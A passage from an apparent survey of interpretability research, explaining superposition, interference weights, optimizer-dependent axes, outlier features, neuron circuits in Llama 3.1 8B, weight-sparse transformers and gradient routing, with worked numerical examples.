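$$w_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

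Applying the ReLU to the dot product of $h$ with a feature's direction reads that feature back. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and $-0.5$ with each of the other two.

| Active features | $h$ | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | $(0.5, 0.87)$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $(0, 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

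When one feature is active, the decoder recovers it exactly. When two are active, it still identifies both but recovers them at half strength. Three equally active features cancel, so no decoder could distinguish them from an input with no active features, and the code works only because such inputs are rare.

Coordinate 1 has entries of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, so deleting it harms all of them. Feature 1 disappears, and the readouts for features 2 and 3 fall from 1 to 0.75. Deleting coordinate 2 leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, because either one now gives a readout of 0.25 for both. Neither coordinate is the location of a single feature. Ablating a feature's direction doesn't isolate the feature here either, because $w_1$ points along coordinate 1 and removing it is the same as deleting that coordinate.

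An overlap of 0.5 is large, but it is the smallest that three directions in a plane allow. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap is always at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n - m}{m(n-1)}} .$$

With 10,000 features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, this lower bound is only about 0.035. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when features are either on or off and their directions are spread as evenly as possible, the ReLU decoder can identify every combination of active features, as long as the number active at once stays below a limit that grows like $\sqrt{m}$. If the combinations are random and an occasional failure is acceptable, the limit is much higher, on the order of $m/\log n$.

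### Why this is a separate argument from symmetry

The toy network also has a symmetry, because replacing $W$ with $OW$ for any rotation $O$ doesn't change what it computes, since $(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top W$. This symmetry is one reason to object to coordinate 1, as the axes could have been different. Superposition adds the objection that different axes wouldn't help, because three features cannot each have their own axis when there are only two.

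Symmetry can mix features across coordinates even without superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features on perpendicular axes and rotate them by 45 degrees. Both coordinates now respond to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular, and rotating back separates them completely. Their survey therefore defines superposition by whether feature directions overlap and a decoder can still recover the features, not by how single neurons respond.

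Superposition can also occur when the architecture singles out particular axes, as the nonlinearity in an MLP does for its neurons. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis privileged. When they added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy network, with ten features and five neurons, features aligned with neurons, and at low sparsity many neurons each represented a single feature. At higher sparsity, neurons each represented several features, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron represents, but the neuron may represent several features.

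Using quantities that stay the same under every symmetry therefore removes the dependence on the choice of coordinates, but not the interference between features. Rotating the network leaves every overlap in $W^\top W$ unchanged, including the unwanted $-0.5$.

### Computations that share neurons

So far the network has only stored features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature. A separate circuit for each feature needs two ReLU neurons, as in the $2|x|$ network of the previous section, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way. Given 100 sufficiently sparse features, the trained networks handled more features than separate circuits would allow.

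One pattern they traced shows how this can make an ablation experiment misleading. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2)$ and adds half of its activation to output 1 and twice its activation to output 2. When $x_1 = 1$, output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives 4 when it should receive nothing. When $x_2 = -1$, output 2 correctly receives 1, and output 1 receives an error of only 0.25. Another neuron corrects the large error by strongly inhibiting output 2 in the first case. Ablating that second neuron produces a large false signal in output 2, although its role is to cancel a side effect. The first neuron is also easy to mislabel, since its strongest activations all come from $x_1$.

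Training does not always find such shared circuits. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 ReLU neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. In 2025 Braun and colleagues found that the network beat the obvious strategy of handling 50 features and ignoring the rest, and took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then traced the advantage to an extra linear term that the setup had mixed into the task. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed that term, ordinary squared-error training produced a network that handled half the features and ignored the rest. The network shared neurons among features only when they penalized large errors more heavily. It then used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features they tested, moving one feature's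 activation pattern onto the other's neurons made the other feature appear in the output.

There is less evidence from language models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are wide substitutes for an MLP, trained so that only a few of their hidden units are active at a time. While tracing how a model predicts the word "red", the paper found two transcoder units whose output weights are close to combinations of four neurons each, with nearly the same four for both. Each unit picks out an interpretable part of what one polysemantic neuron responds to. The paper calls this weak evidence for superposition, and its subtitle is "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) finds computations spread over several heads in attention layers.

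### One weight, several features

If features share dimensions, they must also share the weights that connect them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition. In their simplest example, a model stores two features in one dimension, as $x_1 - x_2$, and doubles both with a single weight of 2. That weight can't be divided between the features, because doubling either one requires the full 2.

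In the triangle, editing one such weight changes three connections. The effective connection from feature $j$ to readout $i$ is the entry $U_{ij}$ of $U = W^\top W$. Researchers call these entries virtual weights because the network stores only the factors. Ideally, $U_{ii}$ would be 1 and all other entries zero, so the $-0.5$ entries are interference. Setting the first entry of $w_2$ to zero removes the interference between features 1 and 2, but it also reduces $U_{22}$ from 1 to 0.75 and increases the interference between features 2 and 3 from $-0.5$ to $-0.75$.

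Olah and colleagues trained a larger version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from two random initializations. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later ranked the virtual weights in a related toy model with 128 features. Deleting the lowest-ranked weights lowered the loss, so some of the interference was harmful.

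It is unclear whether safety researchers can ignore interference. Olah and colleagues think researchers probably can when studying what a model has learned to do, but say this needs serious scrutiny. Interference matters more for attacks. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Interference weights in a trained language model

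In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic looked for the same thing in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They left out normalization so every path through the model would be a fixed product of matrices, and replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. Multiplying the matrices between tokens, positions, features and output scores gave 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters.

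They measured two properties of a virtual weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score of token $j$, this is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1 - p_j)\big],$$

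where $s$ is the activation at the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect, if its target is never a plausible next token when its source is active.

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

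The weight exists because the direct connections between 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens all pass through 256 dimensions, so training cannot set the nearly 17 million connections independently. For the same reason, nobody can delete only the connection from "IN" to "utions". Changing the embedding of "IN" changes its connections to all other outputs, and changing the output vector of "utions" changes its connections from all other tokens. This example is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't depend on the transcoder or on a theory of what a feature is.

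The size of a weight is a useful but unreliable guide to its importance. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are helpful and easy to interpret. They are more misleading for a feature that responds to line breaks. Its largest positive inputs come from the position in the text, but position also reaches it through attention with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two sum to nearly a constant. The most important inputs are negative and stop the feature from responding to other whitespace.

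Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss, initially 3.38, by about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it far more. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range, so effectiveness does not separate them cleanly.

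The remaining weights are still far too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent had positive helpfulness. Just 2.4 percent of all weights would account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but that is about eight million weights, more than the original model has parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that their units are the wrong ones, and that the same model would look sparser if described with units such as languages or parts of speech. Some of their transcoder features were polysemantic. They don't expect a better way of scoring weights to fix this.

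### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Counting shows that the input and output tokens outnumber the dimensions, 4,096 to 256. Nobody has a comparable list of the features inside a large language model, so Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they have possible causes other than superposition and rotated axes.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise from an accident of initialization. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes favor the same neuron for two features, and noise or a penalty on activations can then preserve this overlap. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports Lecomte and colleagues' mathematical result that such collisions can produce polysemantic neurons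 even when neurons outnumber features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), starting the biases at a negative average made neurons about as specialized as the best penalty on activations did, and at a lower loss, so initialization affects how polysemantic the trained network is.

Measurement errors can also make a neuron look more or less polysemantic than it is. A neuron that detects the word "bank" will respond to it in texts about rivers and texts about money, so a standard score counts the neuron as polysemantic even though it detects only one word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) corrected for this in GPT-2 and reclassified 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in one layer and 10.4 percent on average across layers. The paper describes this estimate as conservative, but even doubling it would leave most polysemantic neurons unexplained. Conversely, a neuron may seem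 to have one clear meaning without having it. According to Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those for a real neuron.

No one has measured how much each cause of polysemanticity contributes in a large model. Ablating a polysemantic neuron harms every feature that depends on it, whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. If the features are rotated relative to the neurons, other axes can separate them. If they collided at initialization, a network of the same size could have given each its own neuron. If there are more features than neurons, separating them requires more directions than the layer has neurons, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to learn those directions.

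## The case for neurons and individual weights

Many weight settings compute the same function, but the architecture and the optimizer influence which one a training run reaches. If they treat some axes differently from others, what a network learns may line up with those axes. One can therefore accept every symmetry described above and still argue that certain coordinates are good units for explaining trained models. The evidence for this is strongest for MLP neurons. For individual weights, it comes almost entirely from networks that researchers trained in special ways to make the weights meaningful.

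### The nonlinearity singles out neurons

An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each hidden entry separately, so features spread over the same neurons can interfere there. If two features have the values 1 and 2 and each has its own ReLU neuron, the ReLU leaves both values unchanged. If the features instead lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, one neuron receives $(1+2)/\sqrt2 = 2.12$ and the other $(1-2)/\sqrt2 = -0.71$. The ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, and rotating back gives 1.5 and 1.5, so the difference between the features is lost. Training can avoid such errors by giving features their own neurons, as happened at low sparsity in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

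Neurons form a privileged basis for an MLP's hidden activations. The MLP's outputs have no privileged basis, because nothing acts on individual entries of the residual stream except the normalization gains. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work comparing neurons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used MLP outputs to represent the neurons, which made neurons look worse than they are.

### Adam's updates depend on the axes

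The optimizer can favor some axes even where the architecture doesn't. Adam, long the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight: $m$, the average of its gradient $g$, and $v$, the average of $g^2$. Apart from a correction for the first few steps, it changes the weight by

$$-\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Each weight thus gets its own step size.

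Suppose two weights have the gradient $(3, 1)$. If we ignore the minus sign and the learning rate, gradient descent steps along $(3, 1)$, while Adam's first step is $(1, 1)$ because Adam divides each entry by its size, leaving only the sign. If we then rotate the axes 45 degrees clockwise, the same gradient becomes $(1.41, 2.83)$. Gradient descent steps along $(1.41, 2.83)$, which is still $(3, 1)$ in the old axes. Adam steps along $(1, 1)$ again, which is $(1.41, 0)$ in the old axes, a different direction from before.

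Adam's path depends on the choice of coordinates because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring then rotating doesn't give the same result as rotating then squaring. Only reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the path essentially unchanged. Muon, a newer optimizer, handles the gradient $G$ of a weight matrix as a whole. It decomposes $G$ into $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and uses $UV^\top$ as the update. Rotating $G$ to $OG$ changes the decomposition to $(OU)\Sigma V^\top$ and the update to $O\,UV^\top$, which is the old update rotated.

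*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) sorts nine optimizers by whether rotating the starting weights, in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged, only rotates the whole training path. This holds for gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam that divides every entry by one shared number. It fails for Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor, because each applies a nonlinear operation to individual entries.

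Singh then used all nine optimizers to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 by fitting a product of two factors to measurements too few to determine it. With each optimizer at its best learning rate, the four that pass the test had errors of at most 0.313 in every run, while the five that fail had errors of at least 0.337. On larger matrices, Shampoo and signum did not fit this pattern. The axes also account for only part of the gap. A modified Adam that passes the test but still gives different rows different step sizes closed only about 30 percent of the distance between Adam and its shared-number version.

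Singh tested this more directly on transformers, training pairs of small two-layer models to add numbers modulo 47. The two copies in each pair initially computed exactly the same function, but Singh had rotated the query and key matrices of each head in one copy. Both copies then saw the same data in the same order. Under Adam, they differed from the first step, by about ten thousand times as much as control pairs whose copies differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the difference between their query-key products $W_Q^\top W_K$ was 56 percent of the size of the product. Rotations inside a head cannot change this product, so Adam had reached different solutions, not the same solution in rotated coordinates. Under gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the control pairs. Under Muon, both kinds of pair drifted apart later in training, by the same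 amount.

This refutes the idea that the axes inside an attention head are irrelevant to an ordinary trained model, but it doesn't show that a single query coordinate means anything. If the initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution, as they commonly do, the rotated weights were as likely a starting point as the original ones, so the 56 percent resembles the effect of changing the random seed.

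Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested whether the usual parameter axes are good ones for Adam. They rotated the gradients, let Adam compute its step in the rotated space, and rotated the step back. Rotating all the parameters together slowed training by 16 percent for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96 percent for a small vision transformer. Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same neuron did no harm, and GPT-2 trained slightly faster. Adam evidently benefits from keeping the weights of different neurons apart, and much less from keeping one neuron's incoming weights apart from each other. This supports the case for neurons more than the case for individual weights. But Adam did clearly better with each layer rotated to the singular directions of its gradient than on the usual axes, so those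 aren't the best axes for it.

### Outlier features

The effect of the optimizer's axes is easiest to see in the residual stream. In many language models, including GPT-2 and Llama, a few entries of the residual stream vector are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and they are the same entries for every input. Researchers call them outlier features. They make it hard to store a model's numbers in only 4 or 8 bits. They are also surprising, because almost nothing in the architecture distinguishes one entry from another.

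Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, traced these outliers to the optimizer. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed values and close to the number of entries if a single entry dominates. Removing biases and the separate normalization gains did not remove the outliers. GPT-2 models had a kurtosis of 140 when trained with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, and about 3 with gradient descent.

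The models trained with gradient descent were also worse at predicting text, which could have explained the difference. Kaul and colleagues therefore built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients by fixed random matrices before Adam processes them. This removed the outliers without reducing performance. OrthoAdam and a change to the softmax in attention together reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

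This result only partly supports the case for coordinates, because an axis can be privileged without being informative. In models trained with Adam, individual entries of the residual stream do differ from rotated ones. But the same entries stand out for every input, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are artifacts of the optimizer that correspond to no meaningful feature.

Muon should weaken the privilege, and it is no longer rare. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several production-scale language models that use it. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of three changes meant to prevent outliers, and describes it as eliminating privileged bases. But the project's code page, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), reports that models with 1.4 billion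 parameters trained on 100 billion tokens had an excess kurtosis of 1,819 with Adam and 361 with Muon alone. Normally distributed values have an excess kurtosis of zero, so Muon removed most of the effect, but what remained was still large.

Of the optimizers tested in *Beyond Outliers* (2025), Muon gave the lowest ratio of the largest activation to the median one, but a higher learning rate raised this ratio for all of them. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that the optimizer's effect on the larger model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens has to be separated from the effect of the architectural changes. Ruan and colleagues also found that models trained with Muon spread information more evenly over directions in their hidden states. However, their measure doesn't change under rotation, so it can't show whether those directions line up with the axes.

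Even Adam seems to leave most of the residual stream's orientation open. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models of GPT-2 Small's size from different random seeds with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. After Oskin aligned two of the models by their output vocabularies, their middle layers still represented concepts along axes about 90 degrees apart, as far apart as unrelated axes would be. Oskin also drew random axes before training and added a term to the loss that rewarded the model for using them. The model adopted those axes with no drop in quality. If any randomly drawn axes work equally well, the ones a model learns by default are unlikely to have much meaning of their own.

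The optimizer therefore gives a reason to expect unusual coordinates in the residual stream, but no reason to expect interpretable ones. This does not affect the argument from the nonlinearity, because an MLP trained with Muon still applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test whether neurons are good units in practice. Their main task is subject-verb agreement. Given the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number, such as "The parent". Some versions put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The score $m$ is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

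A circuit is a set of nodes $C$, here neurons at particular positions in the text, that is supposed to carry the behavior. To evaluate one, Arora and colleagues replace every other node's activation with its average over a dataset. Write $m(C)$ for the resulting score, $m(\text{all})$ for the intact model's score, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the score when all nodes have their average values. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

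where $\bar C$ contains all the nodes outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the job alone, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the job. (Despite its name, lower completeness is better.) If the intact model prefers the right verb by 4 points, a fully ablated one by 0 and the circuit alone by 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9.

Nobody can test every set of neurons, so the method ranks individual neurons by attribution, an estimate of each neuron's effect on $m$, and selects the highest-ranked ones. The estimate is the change in a neuron's activation between the two partner sentences, multiplied by the gradient of $m$ with respect to that activation. The ranking doesn't depend on a neuron's scale, which is arbitrary in a gated MLP like Llama's, because multiplying the activation by $c$ divides the gradient by $c$.

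When Arora and colleagues used a standard method called integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar quality. Both kinds of circuit describe the same block of the same model, but only the activations have axes picked out by the nonlinearity. This is the clearest evidence that a privileged basis matters in a large language model.

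Integrated gradients average the gradient over several intermediate activations, ten in this case. With this method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and part of the nonlinearity as constants and needs only one gradient computation. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This closed the gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, even though those SAEs have a learned dictionary eight times as large as the vectors they rewrite. Neurons also avoid a problem with SAEs, which reproduce activations only approximately and leave an error that nobody can interpret.

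The finding that neurons match SAEs therefore depends on the attribution method, but neurons already outperformed MLP outputs with the older method. RelP also performed best on a separate benchmark for circuit finding, so it is not an arbitrary choice, and the final evaluation always uses the original model. However, RelP only slightly improved the circuits of SAEs on MLP outputs and did not improve those of SAEs on the residual stream, so a better way of finding SAE circuits could put SAEs ahead of neurons again.

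Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task, and the test sentences follow four templates. Arora and colleagues partly address this by ranking neurons without the partner sentences, which would rarely be available for natural behaviors, and neurons remained the most compact choice. But the test sentences still came from templates, so the experiment gives little evidence about how many neurons a behavior such as refusal or deception would involve.

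### From Dallas to Austin

The second case involves two steps of reasoning. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used cross-layer transcoders, which are learned replacements for all of a model's MLPs, to find such steps in another model. Arora and colleagues looked for the steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

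Attribution selected 257 neurons for this question. Arora and colleagues used automatically written descriptions of what activates each neuron to pick 23 neurons that seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, which correspond to those Lindsey and colleagues had found: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Nothing changed for the states group.

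They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this kind. The neuron was described as activating on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. A single coordinate can therefore control an identifiable step in a model with 8 billion parameters.

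The interpretation of the groups is less certain. The experimenters picked 23 of 257 neurons by their descriptions, so they could have favored neurons that fit the expected explanation, and they could choose a different constant for each group. Some of the descriptions match their group only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". Such neurons may contribute to the answer while also doing other things.

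A sparse circuit is not necessarily interpretable, because the few neurons that matter for a task can each be polysemantic. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even more numerous. For subject-verb agreement, it took about 100,000 of them to reach just over 80 percent faithfulness.

### Training with most weights at zero

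If ordinary training doesn't make coordinates meaningful enough, researchers can change the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After each AdamW step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

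Requiring most weights to be zero removes most of the freedom that makes coordinates arbitrary. Rotating a mostly zero matrix generally fills it with nonzero numbers, which breaks the requirement. Coordinates can still be reordered and rescaled, but the residual stream cannot be rotated, and the axes inside attention heads cannot be changed freely. Even a single coordinate of the residual stream or an attention head might then have a meaning.

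Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that could do the task while all other nodes stayed at their average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

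The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive after any opening quote, and another is positive after a double quote and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string, where it determines the type of closing quote. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so one can almost read the mechanism directly from the weights.

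Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested to decide whether to write one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on untested inputs is stronger evidence for the circuit than a diagram of it.

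Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. In a comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this inefficiency "a terrible cost" of being certain that there are no interference weights. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also serve other functions.

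Researchers have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, by training the two together with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotes and mapped that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type of quote. The method worked less well in a second example. It is the most promising way around the extra compute that sparse models require, but so far it has been tried on only two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

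### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The search for the smallest circuit has a weakness too, because it can find circuits for tasks the model probably never learned. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version, with "he" and "she". Training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts with other functions.

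In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many circuits did this, and they failed on nearly all sentences in which both names had the same gender, while the full model got 81 percent of those right. These circuits were small, readable and accurate on the sentences used to find them, but they followed a different rule from the model.

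Drori blames the search rather than weight-sparse training. Part of the problem may be that Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. A comment on the post suggests that recent work on neuron circuits could have the same problem, though the commenter hadn't checked. In a very large network, one can usually find a set of nodes whose removal has effects that happen to cancel out in the required way. The neuron circuits in Llama are less exposed to this, because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution instead of searching for the set with the best score. To settle the matter, one could remove random or deliberately unfavorable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, as the comment suggests, since a faithful circuit should still work without them.

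### Descriptions of single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search. They delete one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model and record where in a text the predictions change. A language model then reads the passages with the largest changes and writes up to 100 short rules, as code, for when the weight matters.

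To score a rule, they delete the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Write $L_0$ for the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ for the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ for the loss when the weight is present only where rule $f$ applies. Then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

is the share of the weight's effect that the rule captures. The same calculation with the weight present only where the rule does *not* apply should give a value near zero. A weight counts as interpretable if the recovery is at least 0.75, the opposite value is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. One weight in the model of Gao and colleagues passes almost perfectly with the rule that the current word is "import" or "from".

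Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim summarize their result as 12 to 31 percent of a sparse model's weights having a single short description. The figure depends on how strict the test is. They scored each rule on the text used to write it, on new text, and on ten further samples of text, where the average had to clear the threshold reliably:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
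| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages refer to nonzero weights in MLP layers. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

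The results in the last column favor sparse training but count against individual weights in ordinary models, where almost none passed. Even in the sparse models, a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of the rules only check whether the current word belongs to a short list. However, rules of this kind cannot express features such as "refers to a person", so the method may miss weights that have a clear role.

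A neuron's individual weights can also reveal more than its activation, which is only the sum of their effects. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for verbs of speaking, such as "whispered". Some of its incoming weights activate it on those verbs, but others suppress it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed", and several respond to punctuation.

### Reserving neurons and heads for a capability

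Another way to give coordinates a meaning, which takes less compute, is to decide in advance which of them should hold a capability. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues blocked some gradients during training, depending on the data, so that particular examples changed only particular parts of the network. They used this method, for instance, to divide an image model's representation into two halves with different features, and to confine a capability to a region they could later delete. They chose the regions largely by trial and error.

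Several successors appeared in 2025. Ghosal and colleagues confined the memorization of specific examples to parts of the MLP layers, and Schoepf and colleagues moved unwanted knowledge into neurons added after training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking and used it to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology.

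Articles labeled as biology passed through the whole network but updated only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, Shilov and colleagues switched off the reserved parts so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the network normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

If biology articles are instead left out of the training data, every article that the labels miss teaches the model some biology. With reserved neurons, much of that knowledge still ends up in the reserved parts, because once labeled examples have started to build up biology there, unlabeled ones mostly update those parts too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The model had seen 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but after the removal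 it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000. The leakage shrank as they increased the model size from 8 to 64 million parameters.

At any given level of general ability, the Wikipedia model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, as intended. It needed 350 steps of further training on a mixture that was half biology to match an unfiltered model at biology, as many as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after a standard method that suppresses knowledge once training is over. The loss in general ability was equivalent to losing 5 to 6 percent of the training computation, a tiny fraction of the loss from weight sparsity.

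Gradient routing supports a weaker claim about coordinates than weight sparsity does. It assigns knowledge to a group of heads and neurons, which the symmetries preserve anyway, and doesn't make individual heads or neurons interpretable. Users must name the capability before training, so the method cannot locate a behavior that nobody anticipated. Shilov and colleagues haven't tested it on models of practical size or on dangerous knowledge. They measured removal by how well the model predicts text, because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities. They expect that a user could restore some of the missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt.

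## The case for directions in activation space

To locate a behavior in a trained model, researchers often look for a direction in its activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as Makelov and colleagues state it, a model encodes a feature as a linear subspace of its activations, often a single direction, which can lie at any angle to the axes. Neither argument against coordinates applies to such directions, because they rotate with the network when someone rotates its axes, and a layer can represent far more of them than it has neurons. But researchers have to compute these directions from data, and the result may depend on the data, the method or the random seed.

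### Averages over contrasting prompts

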